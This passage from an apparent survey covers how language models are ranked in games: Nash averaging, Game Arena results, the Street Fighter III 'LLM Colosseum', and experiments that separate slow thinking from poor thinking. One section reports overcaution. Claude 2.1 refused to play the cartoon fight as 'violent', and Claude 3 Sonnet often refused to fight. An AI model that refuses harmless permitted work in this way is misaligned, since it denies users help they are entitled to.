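The simplest approach is to publish the full matrix of results, so readers can see how each pairing went. But a matrix for 39 models has 741 pairings per game, and most people want a ranking.

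### Game-theoretic ratings

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a ranking method that takes the loops into account. It is based on a game in which two people each pick a model to play for them, without seeing the other's choice. In the example above, always picking A is a mistake, because the other person can pick C. The only safe strategy is to pick each model a third of the time. Nash averaging finds this safe mix and rates every model by its average log-odds against the models in it. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A, B and C all get the same rating, as they did before.

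Nash averaging helps when someone enters a copy of C. A now has two opponents it usually loses to, so its average win rate falls to 40%, while B has two it usually beats and rises to 60%. An ordinary ranking puts B first, although none of the original models has changed. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mix between the two copies, and the models stay tied. This matters for arenas because companies release many similar models. Game Arena's November leaderboard includes five versions of Gemini Flash, and if they play alike, any model that does well against their style gets credit for it five times.

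Nash averaging also has serious drawbacks. If one model beats all the others, the safe mix consists of that model alone, and the rest are ranked only by their results against it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly objects that when a test has many tasks, the method may judge a program on just a few of them, even with plenty of data. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the results can also shift the mix abruptly. The method is also hard to extend to games with more than two players, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that earlier attempts lost the guarantee that copies make no difference.

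Game Arena uses a related method for Werewolf, where a model's win rate depends heavily on the role it receives. The method treats the evaluation as a game with three players. Two of them each choose a model and are rewarded when it has a higher win rate than the other's in a given role. The third chooses the role and is rewarded for a large gap between the two models, which steers the evaluation toward roles that separate good players from bad ones. The solution is a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of two models and a role such that no player gains by deviating from it. If there are several, the method takes the one that spreads probability most widely, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a few noisy results in one role. A model's equilibrium rating is its average advantage over the opponents and roles in that distribution.

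In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest equilibrium rating at 0.1%, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest at −6.8%. Ordinary Elo ratings and two methods from voting theory put all eight models in the same order. The equilibrium method gave narrower margins of error, but it had little to correct because the results contained no loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Game Arena's latest results

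Game Arena is the largest attempt so far to run such a ranking permanently. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, owns it and built it with Google DeepMind. Its opening chess exhibition was a knockout, but the official ranking came from a separate all-play-all schedule. In February 2026 it added poker and Werewolf, which both involve hidden information, and Werewolf also involves conversation. Google's own models compete and often win, but Google has published the harnesses and game environments, so outsiders can read the prompts, replay the matches and check that the rules don't favour Gemini.

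By November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues had results from 39 models in 147,015 matches across ten games, which include chess, poker and bargaining but not Werewolf. They combine all ten games in a single Bradley-Terry fit. They weight each match by one divided by the number of matches in that game, so poker, with nearly 30,000 matches, has the same total weight as chess, with about 9,000. The table shows the top five models and Claude Opus 5, which came eighth.

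| Model | Overall rating | Rank in chess | Rank in checkers | Rank in Dots and Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 26 | 6 | 6 |

Carbon is clearly first, since its interval of 416 to 432 is well above every other model's. The order of Argon and Fable 5.2 is uncertain because their intervals overlap. In the middle of the table, from 14th to 24th place, neighbouring models are at most 9 points apart.

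The overall rating is not very good at predicting a particular match. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon implies that it would win 59% of the time, but in chess alone the gap is 276 points, which implies 83%. Combining ten games into one number averages out differences such as Opus 5 ranking sixth in checkers and 26th in chess. In the first release, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were four points apart overall, although Opus 5 beat Sol in every board game except chess, and Sol won at chess, poker and bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their fit assumes a single strength can summarise a model's results across games. They tried six other ways of combining the games, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time.

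Nash averaging might not improve on this. If Carbon beats every other model on average, the ranking would depend entirely on its games. Carbon has played only 3,739 matches, the fewest of any model, because the scheduler stops testing a pair once the better player is obvious.

The choice of games can matter more than the formula. In February 2025, o3-mini led SnakeBench. Two months later, Khan and colleagues ran more than 7,000 matches among 13 models in *ZeroSumEval*. Its games include chess and poker, but also debating, writing maths questions and tricking another model into revealing a password. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first, and o3-mini at high reasoning effort came last.

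## Street Fighter III in real time: when the fastest model wins

*Street Fighter III*, an arcade game from the late 1990s, keeps running while a model works out its next move, unlike chess, poker and the SnakeBench version of Snake, which all wait for an answer. Two characters try to empty each other's health bars with punches, kicks and special attacks, and a character can be hit before its model responds.

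Four developers connected language models to *Street Fighter III* in March 2024, at a San Francisco hackathon run by the French AI company Mistral. One of them, Oulianov, writes in *LLM Colosseum* that the team first wanted models to race cars in *Trackmania*, but nobody had a Windows computer. A teammate then found Diambra, a platform that lets AI programs play arcade fighting games through an emulator, and *Street Fighter* was the only game on it that Oulianov knew. They named the project LLM Colosseum as a joke about Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. The project won no prize, and Oulianov suggests, not very seriously, that this was because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had beaten Mistral's 7B model.

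### How a model throws a punch

The harness describes the fight in text, including both characters' recent moves, health and power bars. The prompt, given in the code and documentation of OpenGenerativeAI's *llm-colosseum* (2024), tells the model that it is the best and most aggressive player in the world and asks for a bulleted list of moves from a menu, such as "Move closer" or "Fireball". The harness then presses the buttons, so the model only has to name a fireball, while a human needs a quick sequence of joystick movements to throw one.

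The game keeps running while both models write. Asking for a list of moves gives the character something to do in the meantime, but the later moves are based on an older view of the fight. If a model answers "Move closer, Medium Punch", its character will throw the punch even if the opponent has jumped away by then.

OpenGenerativeAI says a good fighter needs qualities such as speed, adaptability and the ability to think "50 moves ahead". The prompt left models little room to plan, because their answers were supposed to contain only moves. A model that wrote out a plan first would have broken the format and lost time.

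### GPT-3.5 Turbo beats GPT-4

The first leaderboard covered 342 matches among eight models from OpenAI and Mistral. Mezha.Media gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's Elo rating as 1776, while several versions of GPT-4, a newer and much more capable model, were rated about 1400 to 1500. GPT-3.5 Turbo would be expected to win about 83% of its matches against a model rated 1500. Mistral Small came second, narrowly ahead of a GPT-4 preview model, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is the champion of the Street Fighter III LLM Colosseum*. Oulianov explained that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a good balance of speed and ability, whereas GPT-4 was smarter but much slower.

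Banjo Obayomi, an Amazon employee, then ran the same software with 14 models from Amazon's Bedrock service, which didn't offer OpenAI's models. *14 LLMs fought 314 Street Fighter matches. Here's who won* (Obayomi, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Haiku came first with a rating of 1613 and the larger Claude 3 Sonnet came second with 1557. Haiku was the smallest and fastest of the Claude 3 models. Obayomi thought smaller models had probably done better because their lower latency let them react sooner and make more moves per match.

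His explanation is plausible, but his ratings are weak evidence for it. With random pairings, each model would play about 45 of the 314 matches. At a win rate near 50%, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or roughly 100 Elo points, so Haiku's 56-point lead could easily be luck. The other ratings in *14 LLMs fought 314 Street Fighter matches. Here's who won* also give his explanation some support, but they aren't conclusive. The smaller model led in three of four pairs from the same company, by 16 to 56 points, and trailed by seven points in the fourth. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over the GPT-4 versions is much harder to attribute to chance, since each model in that contest played about 85 matches.

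The original order changed in a later leaderboard from OpenGenerativeAI, which has GPT-4o first at 1912 after 546 fights. GPT-4o was both stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo and faster than the GPT-4 versions before it, so its win fits the same explanation. Some models appear twice, once playing from text and once from screenshots. Neither format was consistently better, as GPT-4o did better with text and GPT-4o mini with screenshots.

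Claude 3 Sonnet, second in Obayomi's contest, came last here when it played from text. OpenGenerativeAI blames slow responses from the model's provider and the model's frequent refusals to fight. The two contests had different opponents, so their ratings aren't directly comparable, but the gaps between Haiku and Sonnet are. The gap was 56 points in Obayomi's contest, and here it was 50 with screenshots and 304 with text. Because it changes this much between setups, it probably reflects the setups more than the two models.

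### Invented moves and a refusal to fight

Some models output moves that weren't among the available options. Obayomi recorded "Special Move", "Jump Cancel" and "Hardest hitting combo of all". Jump canceling is a real technique in fighting games, so the model may have learned the term from text about the genre. Other models repeated a single attack, which Obayomi considered a valid strategy.

Claude 2.1 refused to play. It apologised and wrote, "I do not feel comfortable recommending violent actions or strategies", adding that this applied to fiction too. Anthropic had trained its models to turn down harmful requests, and this one treated a cartoon fight as harmful. The prompt's demand for aggression probably made a refusal more likely. Obayomi found that the Claude 3 models were much better at recognising a harmless request, although Sonnet's later refusals suggest that the problem persisted.

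A refusal has the same effect as a slow answer, since either way the character gets no new orders. A model's rating therefore reflected its speed, its ability to choose only from the listed moves and its willingness to fight, as well as its tactics. Comparison with a random player would have shown how much the tactics contributed. The software has a test mode that chooses moves at random, but the published leaderboard doesn't include it.

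### Why a good answer can lose

In an exam, the reward for an answer depends on the answer and the question. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, write the reward in a real-time game differently:

r = Σ R(a_(t+Δt) | E_(t+Δt))

The reward R for an action a depends on E, the state of the game when the action arrives at time t + Δt, where t is the time of the observation and Δt is the latency. The sum Σ covers the rewards for all the actions in a match. Latency therefore hurts a model both because the game has changed by the time each action arrives and because the model takes fewer actions in a match.

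A simple example shows how these two effects can reverse a ranking. Suppose a move that suits the situation gains one point, on average, and a move that doesn't loses one. A quick model chooses correctly 60% of the time and takes 0.4 seconds, while a careful model chooses correctly 90% of the time but takes longer. Suppose also that the situation has a half-life of one second, meaning that half of all situations have changed after a second and three quarters after two. If the situation has changed, the move is no better than a guess and gains nothing on average. With q as the chance of choosing correctly, the expected gain per second is

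(2q − 1) × 2^(−Δt) / Δt

The first factor is the value of a move that arrives in time, the second is the chance that it does, and dividing by Δt accounts for the number of moves.

| Model | Latency | Moves per minute | Situation unchanged | Gain per move | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.4 s | 150 | 76% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Careful | 0.5 s | 120 | 71% | 0.57 | 68 |
| Careful | 1 s | 60 | 50% | 0.40 | 24 |
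| Careful | 2 s | 30 | 25% | 0.20 | 6 |
| Careful | 4 s | 15 | 6% | 0.05 | 1 |

The quick model overtakes the careful one when the careful model's latency passes about 1.03 seconds. At two seconds, each of the careful model's moves is still worth more than the quick model's, but it makes only a fifth as many. Its individual moves don't become worse than the quick model's until its latency reaches 2.4 seconds. Lists of moves, like those in LLM Colosseum, would partly make up for the slower responses by keeping the character busy, but the moves at the end of each list would be more out of date.

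Speed also helps a model only if its moves are better than break-even. If the quick model were right 50% of the time, it would gain nothing at any speed, and if it were right 40% of the time, answering faster would make it lose faster. Kang and colleagues saw something like this in a simulation of stock trading. A 7B model that took 619 milliseconds per decision lost 3.28% in a day, while a compressed version that took 394 milliseconds lost 12.94%.

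### Compressing a model until it wins

To test the trade-off in *Street Fighter*, Kang and colleagues ran models from the Qwen2.5 family on their own graphics cards, so that the internet and other companies' servers would not affect the comparison. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and each pair played 40 matches. The prompts included worked examples for each character to help the smaller models.

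The researchers changed a model's speed by compressing it with their method, FPX. A model usually stores its numbers in 16 bits each. Using 8 bits makes it faster with almost no loss of quality, and using 4 makes it faster still but often ruins its output. FPX mixes 8-bit and 4-bit layers. It measures how much each layer's output changes when only that layer runs at 4 bits, then gives 4 bits to the layers that change least and 8 bits to the rest. Raising the share of 4-bit layers makes the model faster but lowers its quality.

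The table shows the results for the 3B model against an uncompressed copy of itself, which took 349 milliseconds to answer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Layers at 4 bits | Latency | Perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 222 ms | 6.85 | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 7.03 | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 9.02 | 80.0% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 11.59 | 62.5% |
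| 60% | 178 ms | 17.42 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 ms | Output unusable | 0% |

The paper's abstract describes FPX as improving the win rate "by up to 80%", but 80% is the win rate itself. An even match would give 50%, and ordinary 8-bit compression already gives 72.5%. That is only three wins fewer out of 40 matches, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The drop after the peak is clear, from 32 wins to five.

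The first row is probably the best evidence that speed matters. The 8-bit model is nearly identical to its opponent apart from being 36% faster, and it won 29 of 40 matches. Kang and colleagues write that a 20% cut in response time was enough to win consistently. That is believable given the first row, but none of their published results tests a cut of that size at equal quality.

Speed helps only up to a point, because a character's action takes about 200 milliseconds to complete and answering faster than that gains nothing. This explains why the win rate peaks near 200 milliseconds, where further compression still lowers quality but no longer allows extra moves. It also explains why the fastest model among the top six, a 1.5B model at 142 milliseconds, came sixth. When speeds were nearly equal, model quality decided the order. A lightly compressed 7B model that took 354 milliseconds had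 a higher rating than the uncompressed 3B model, which took 349. No 14B model made the top six, although 14B models took the first three places in the trading simulation.

These models all answered in a fraction of a second. Hosted frontier models are often much slower. Under the assumptions in the example above, a four-second delay would eliminate nearly all of a strong model's advantage.

### The same game with the clock stopped

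*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, pauses *Street Fighter III* while a model generates its response. If small models succeeded only because of their speed, the strongest models should regain the lead when the game is paused. *Orak* uses the same Diambra platform, and an image-recognition program classifies the opponent's distance for the model as very close, close or far away.

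In the single-player version, a model faces ten increasingly difficult computer opponents and scores 10 points for each one it beats. The best results were 33.3 for o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B and 29.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 19.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.3, while three human novices averaged 20 and a player pressing buttons at random scored 10. Even with unlimited time, the best models beat only about three of the ten opponents, so slowness evidently wasn't the only reason that models "fight pretty badly", as Oulianov had noticed in the original contest.

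Park and colleagues also had eight models play each other head-to-head as the same character, Ken, again with the game paused. The winner was Minitron-8B, a small open model that had scored 23.3 against the computer. They suggest that an opponent's moves change how the game works. The result could also be luck, since each pair played only three rounds. Strong models may also have little to reason about in *Street Fighter* when the harness reduces it to a menu of about 20 moves. Kang and colleagues similarly judged its strategic depth to be limited. A small model can still win this game without being faster, which weakens the case that latency alone explains the 2024 leaderboards.

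The faster model does not always win in real time. Park and colleagues also tested models on the strategy game *StarCraft II* in real time, against an easy computer opponent. GPT-4o took 27 seconds per step and won every game, while GPT-4o mini took 20 seconds and lost every game. Both had won every game in the paused version.

### Training a small fighter

In 2024, TechTalks' *LLMs battle it out in Street Fighter* suggested getting around the trade-off by letting a strong model play without a time limit, then training a small, fast model on its games. Andrew Hinh, a computer science student, tried a related approach in the summer of 2025. He built a browser version of the game and trained small open models by having them play against themselves. Oulianov reports that one of them, Qwen3-8B, beat GPT-5. Qwen3-8B had both practice and speed on its side, so the result doesn't show how much each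 contributed.

Hinh's later thesis with Doo and Wu at Santa Clara University, *Comparing LLM Architectures in Street Fighter III* (2026), describes a live benchmark that compares ability, latency and cost together. Models receive the screen and a structured description of the fight, and reply with button presses. Hinh, Doo and Wu argue that such a narrow test exposes trade-offs between designs that are easy to miss in offline tests. Including cost makes sense because better hardware or a more expensive service can make a model faster, so a ranking that ignores cost partly rewards spending.

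A strong model can also help a fast one without retraining it. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6.1-sol to help Jev, a fast decision model. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol analyzed Jev's mistakes and wrote instructions for it. Jev's average score across six types of game rose from 13.5 to 24.2 out of 100, and it never had to wait for the slower model during play.

### Is speed a nuisance or part of the skill?

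Latency is arguably a nuisance because much of it has nothing to do with the model. The same model answers sooner on better chips or with a shorter queue. To show off its hardware, the chip company Groq published a video of Google's small Gemma 7B model fighting an OpenAI model, which suited that purpose because hardware affects who wins. *LM Fight Arena* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a *Mortal Kombat II* contest, lists the variable latency of commercial services among its limitations. A ranking that includes these delays can also go out of date when a provider upgrades its servers, even if no model has changed.

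On the other side, a block that arrives after the punch is useless. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, a multiplayer shooting game for AI agents, argue that "the value of a decision is strictly bounded by its timeliness". A model's delays also matter when it commentates on a live match or steers a robot, and someone who chooses a model for such a job from a paused test may pick the wrong one. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, outscored Jev in five of six games with the clock stopped, but averaged 1.5 points to Jev's 13.5 with the clock running. Better models still have this problem. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the hardest tasks at normal speed and 75% when paused.

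Part of the delay comes from the model. Total latency is roughly the sum of network and queue time, the time to read the prompt, and the number of tokens in the reply multiplied by the time per token. Time in a queue doesn't measure a model's ability, but writing 2,000 tokens before throwing a punch is the model's mistake. Reasoning effort directly changes the model's share of the delay. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test that uses the game *League of Legends*, GPT-6 Astra completed 25.0% of tasks at low effort and 16.7% at high effort, probably because it answered in about 7 seconds at low effort and 17 at high effort.

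Whether a benchmark should count speed depends on what the ranking is for. It makes sense to pause the game while models respond if the aim is to compare their tactics, especially since Wang and colleagues found that real-time play can narrow the gap between strong and weak models in competitive games. A ranking used to choose a model for live use should include the delays. The 2024 leaderboards were closer to this second kind of test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's victory is better evidence about OpenAI's services that spring than about which model had the better tactics.

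*OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during each call, then runs it forward by the model's measured thinking time before carrying out the action. It leaves out models whose timings include network delays, queues or retries, because counting those would be unfair. This rule is reasonable but hard to apply to models that run only on their makers' servers, as most frontier models do.

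## Separating slow thinking from poor thinking: experiments that control the clock

When a model loses a real-time game, the result doesn't show whether it chose a bad move or chose a good one too late. Pan and colleagues recorded a game of Snake in which a good move came too late. The snake advanced one square every 667 milliseconds. The model saw the board at tick 201 and chose left, which was safe, but took 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake had moved down a square, and turning left from there killed it at tick 203.

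A model can lose because it replies too slowly or because it misreads the board, and the score is the same either way. To find out how often each happens, researchers have to run the same task at different speeds and see which losses disappear. The 2024 *Street Fighter* leaderboards used a single speed, so they can't show how much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead came from quick replies.

### A clock that counts tokens

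*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games built for this purpose. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, apples vanish if the snake takes too long to reach them. In Overcooked, the player makes soup in a kitchen with a scripted partner that acts on its own.

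The clock counts tokens instead of seconds. If the setting is 8,000 tokens per step, the game moves forward after 8,000 tokens whether or not the agent has finished. If an answer is ready, the game carries it out. If not, it applies a default action, which is to keep going in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and to stand still in Overcooked. In Snake, an agent that needs 20,000 tokens to decide misses two steps, and its answer takes effect on the third, when the snake is already two squares further on.

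Wen and colleagues could change the difficulty separately, for example by adding obstacles in Snake. They compared three agents. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3 to give a short answer at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1 to reason for as long as it needed and then return a series of moves. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column converts tokens into time at 0.047 seconds per token, the rate Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own service.

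| Tokens per step | Time per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 min | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 13 min | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 min | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 min | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent played very well when it had 25 minutes per step, so its low scores at faster settings must come from acting too late. The reactive agent's score didn't depend on the clock, so its losses come from poor moves. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. These "real-time" tests are still much slower than an arcade game, since even the fastest setting allows three minutes for one step of Snake.

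In AgileThinker, R1 reasons continuously about the last position it received, even after the game has moved on. Toward the end of each step, V3 receives the current position and R1's unfinished reasoning, then chooses the move. In one game of Snake, V3 playing alone went for the nearest apple and was trapped three moves later. R1 playing alone identified the trap but was still working from an old position. AgileThinker used R1's analysis of the trap and headed for a safer apple.

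AgileThinker scored 0.50 on hard games, more than three times the reactive agent's score. In Snake it sometimes scored lower than a single-model agent, although Wen and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent. At 32,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker scored 0.83 and planning alone scored 0.96. At 4,000 tokens, AgileThinker scored 0.42 and V3 alone scored 0.48. The extra computing power needed to run two models explains little of AgileThinker's advantage, because it still beat both single-model agents in all three games when its two models had to share the speed of one.

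R1 averaged only 0.01 when it was simply cut off at a token limit, because in most cases it had not yet reached a usable answer.

Wen and colleagues warn that a token clock may be unfair for comparing different model families, because they split text into tokens differently and have different architectures. If one model writes 200 tokens a second and another writes 50, a step of 8,000 tokens gives the first 40 seconds and the second 160, so the faster model gains no advantage from its speed. They therefore use the gym to compare ways of building an agent from the same models, not to rank models.

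### The same minigame live, slowed and paused

*Gym-Anything-RT* tests frontier models with a clock that runs in seconds. Coding agents built its 100 minigames, and other agents checked them for ways to avoid acting in real time, such as a brake that stops the moving parts. In Rotating On-Screen Keyboard, the model has to enter an eight-character code by clicking keys on a keyboard that keeps turning in three dimensions. The model sees screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard.

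The harness can run each minigame live, slow down every clock inside it, or freeze it while the model decides. The benchmark also has a non-real-time version of each minigame. These are GPT-6 Astra's pass rates at the highest difficulty.

| Condition | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | – | 17% |
| 16 times slower | – | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
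| Paused | 58% | 75% |
| Non-real-time version | 58% | 66% |

At very high effort, Astra failed 25 of the 100 minigames even without time pressure. It failed another 66 only because of the clock, assuming the minigames it passed live are among those it passed paused. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, failed mostly because of poor play. Averaged over all five difficulty levels, it passed 6% live and 30% paused, so lateness accounts for 24 percentage points of its failures and poor play for 70. The open model Qwen3.8-27B passed only 2% of the non-real-time versions, so faster hardware would hardly help it.

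Extra reasoning helped Astra only when it had time to use it. Raising its reasoning effort improved its pass rate from 58% to 66% on the non-real-time versions, but only from 8% to 9% in real time, a difference of one minigame.

The paused and non-real-time conditions both let the model take its time, but only the non-real-time condition changes the game itself. In paused play, the keyboard still turns between decisions, so the model has to follow the motion. In the non-real-time versions, the clock runs as usual, but waiting does no harm. The keyboard keeps its starting layout while the model decides, and in a cooking minigame, the food reaches the right colour and stays there.

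Astra did better on the paused minigames than on the non-real-time ones, even though the non-real-time ones should be easier. The most likely reason is that paused play returns a short series of frames, while the non-real-time versions ran live and returned one screenshot at a time. Most of the non-real-time versions still require some reasoning about change over time, and pausing those raised Luna's pass rate from 20% to 31%.

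The extra frames may also explain part of the 18-point gap between paused play and play slowed by a factor of 64. The benchmark paper suggests that some minigames stay hard as long as anything keeps moving. But at that speed, ten seconds of thought takes only 0.16 seconds of game time, so lateness alone should rarely cause failure.

Astra could also get around its slowness by writing code. When the researchers allowed this, its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. Its scripts read the screen and acted between its replies. On the rotating keyboard, one script found the right keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Code raised the pass rate on the non-real-time versions by only eight points, so most of the live gain probably came from speed. But in a minigame about tilting a board, Astra's script failed even though it tracked the ball and steered it from point to point.

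One of the benchmark's authors also played 20 of the minigames live, without having seen them before, and solved nine, or 45%, compared with Astra's 9%. With only one player and 20 minigames, the 95% margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way.

### Training a model against the clock

Models usually learn to reason on tasks without a time limit, such as mathematics problems, so their training doesn't teach them when to stop thinking. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different training would help, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on Snake and Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a busy road. The clock also counts tokens but is much stricter than Real-Time Reasoning Gym's. At the fastest setting, the game advances every 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words.

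They began with ordinary training, in which the game waits, and added three changes one at a time. The first was to let the game keep moving during training. The second was to show the model each new position as it appeared, even in the middle of its reasoning. The third was to start with a slow clock and speed it up gradually. The clock began at 1,600 tokens per step and became faster every 40 training steps, 640 in all. To end at 50 tokens, each change has to multiply the interval by

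(50/1600)^(40/640) = 0.805

which is a cut of about 19%. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that the model earned in Snake after each addition.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| + game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| + new positions appear during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| + clock speeds up gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

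The model had the same number of parameters in every row and ran on the same token clock, so the improvement from 0.02 to 0.85 came entirely from training. Training could therefore remove at least part of language models' weakness in real-time play. The gains were smaller on a variant of Snake that the model had not trained on, where it had to eat numbered food in order. The full method scored 0.60 at 50 tokens on this variant, barely more than the 0.57 it scored without the gradual clock. It is also unclear how much a frontier model would gain, since Schneider and colleagues trained only one small model on two simple games.

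They also sorted the failures into logic errors and real-time errors. A logic error is a wrong action, such as stepping in front of a car that the model can see. A real-time error is a failure to act, such as thinking in the road until a car arrives. On a Frogger task that was new to the models, with 50 tokens per step, the model with ordinary training lost every game to real-time errors. A model that had to answer before every deadline made no real-time errors but lost 76% of its games to logic errors. The fully trained model won 69% of its games, lost 19% to real-time errors, and lost 12% to logic errors.

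The percentages make these categories look more clear-cut than they are. The snake that turned left too late made the right move for the board the model had seen, so its death doesn't fit well in either group. A frog that steps into a busy lane and then waits there while the model thinks counts as a real-time error, but the mistake may have been entering the lane.

### When the opponents are slow too

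A slow model hurts only itself in a single-player game, but in a multiplayer game it also helps its opponents. Wang and colleagues measured this in their shooting game ROAR, where four players fight until one is left. A player's score is 0.75 times the share of opponents it defeats plus 0.25 times the share of the match it survives. In real-time play, the game advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and a character stands still unless its model has sent a new action. The last two columns come from a separate level in which a single player collects coins.

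| Model | Median latency | Competitive, turn-based | Competitive, 250 ms | Competitive, 40 ms | Alone, turn-based | Alone, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
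| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The two small models at the bottom score slightly higher in real time because their strongest opponents get worse. Gemini's shooting accuracy, for instance, fell from 82% to 23%. When the small models play alone, their scores drop to zero. Their gains in competition aren't evidence of skill, since a player that defeats nobody and survives half the match scores 0.125, and in a related experiment a player that moved at random also rose from 0.09 to 0.12.

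Gemini stayed in first place at every speed, although its lead over Gemma shrank from 0.75 to 0.43. The order changed when Wang and colleagues ran several open models on their own hardware and added a simple hand-written bot. Qwen-3.5 27B outscored the bot 0.45 to 0.25 in turn-based play, but at 40 milliseconds the bot led 0.31 to 0.25. The bot scored 0.37 at every speed when it played alone, so it moved up because the models got worse.

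Shortening the interval changes more than the time pressure, because each action lasts for only one step. Qwen-3.5 27B had a new action ready in 75% of the 250-millisecond steps but only 17% of the 40-millisecond ones. In the other steps, its character did nothing. In a cleaner experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the interval at 250 milliseconds and delayed the same model's answers while it played against bots or alone. With three extra seconds of delay, its average score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The model was the same, so the delay must have caused the drop.

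Results from other contests differ on how often speed decides the winner. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models play a two-player war game on a map of hexagons. In turn-based play, Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match, while Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, won 14%. In real time, the reasoning models often lost to faster models without long reasoning. But in *OmniGameArena*, GPT-5.5 had the best results in a two-player game even though it took about 16 seconds per decision and its rivals took four to seven. A slow model can evidently still win if its moves are good enough and the game doesn't change too much while it thinks.

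### What each clock measures

These experiments use four kinds of clock, and the same model can look strong on one and weak on another.

| Clock | While the model thinks | What the score measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited turns | The rules wait for a move | Quality of decisions | A model pays nothing for thinking too long |
| Paused frames | A moving game freezes | Quality of decisions about a moving scene | The number of frames and the time between them affect the score |
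| Token budget | The game advances after a set number of tokens | Whether the model can decide well in few words | Fast and slow models count as equally fast |
| Wall time | The game runs in seconds | The model together with its hardware and network | Results change when a provider upgrades its servers |

Tang and colleagues chose a token clock for *Realtime-Bench* because wall time ties a result to the speed of a particular service. However, the token clock leaves out real differences in speed between models, as well as the time a model takes to read its prompt. Wen and colleagues consider this reading time negligible for long answers, but it could matter a great deal when the answer is a single word such as "left".

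Wall time includes delays not caused by the model or its servers. Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, the wait for an answer, from action age, the time between the observation and the moment the action takes effect. If an answer arrives just after a tick, the harness may hold it until the next one, so a small difference in latency can lose the model a whole move. Some games also let a model prepare for delays. In Pan and colleagues' version of *Flappy Bird*, the model can schedule several flaps in advance. The fast model Jev scored lower live than paused in the other five games, but not in this one.

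A faster clock can also make a hard game useless for comparing models. When Park and colleagues ran *StarCraft II* in real time at its original difficulty, all the models scored zero, so the researchers had to switch to an easy opponent to tell them apart.

Pausing removes only one of the causes of an agent's lower performance in real time. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) studied small, fast models that had learned from slower ones, in a game and in a simulated conveyor belt. On one computer, deciding late and deciding badly reduced performance by about the same amount. The paper recommends reporting the two effects separately.

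The simplest way to separate slow thinking from poor thinking is to run every model both with the game paused while it thinks and in wall time, with the same frames in each, and attribute the difference in score to slowness. A token clock, which advances the game as the model generates tokens, can then help explain that difference. If a model's score drops both on the token clock and in wall time, the model probably writes too much before it answers. If its score drops only in wall time, the cause is mostly slow servers.

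## A Bomberman-style duel: what the software around the model does

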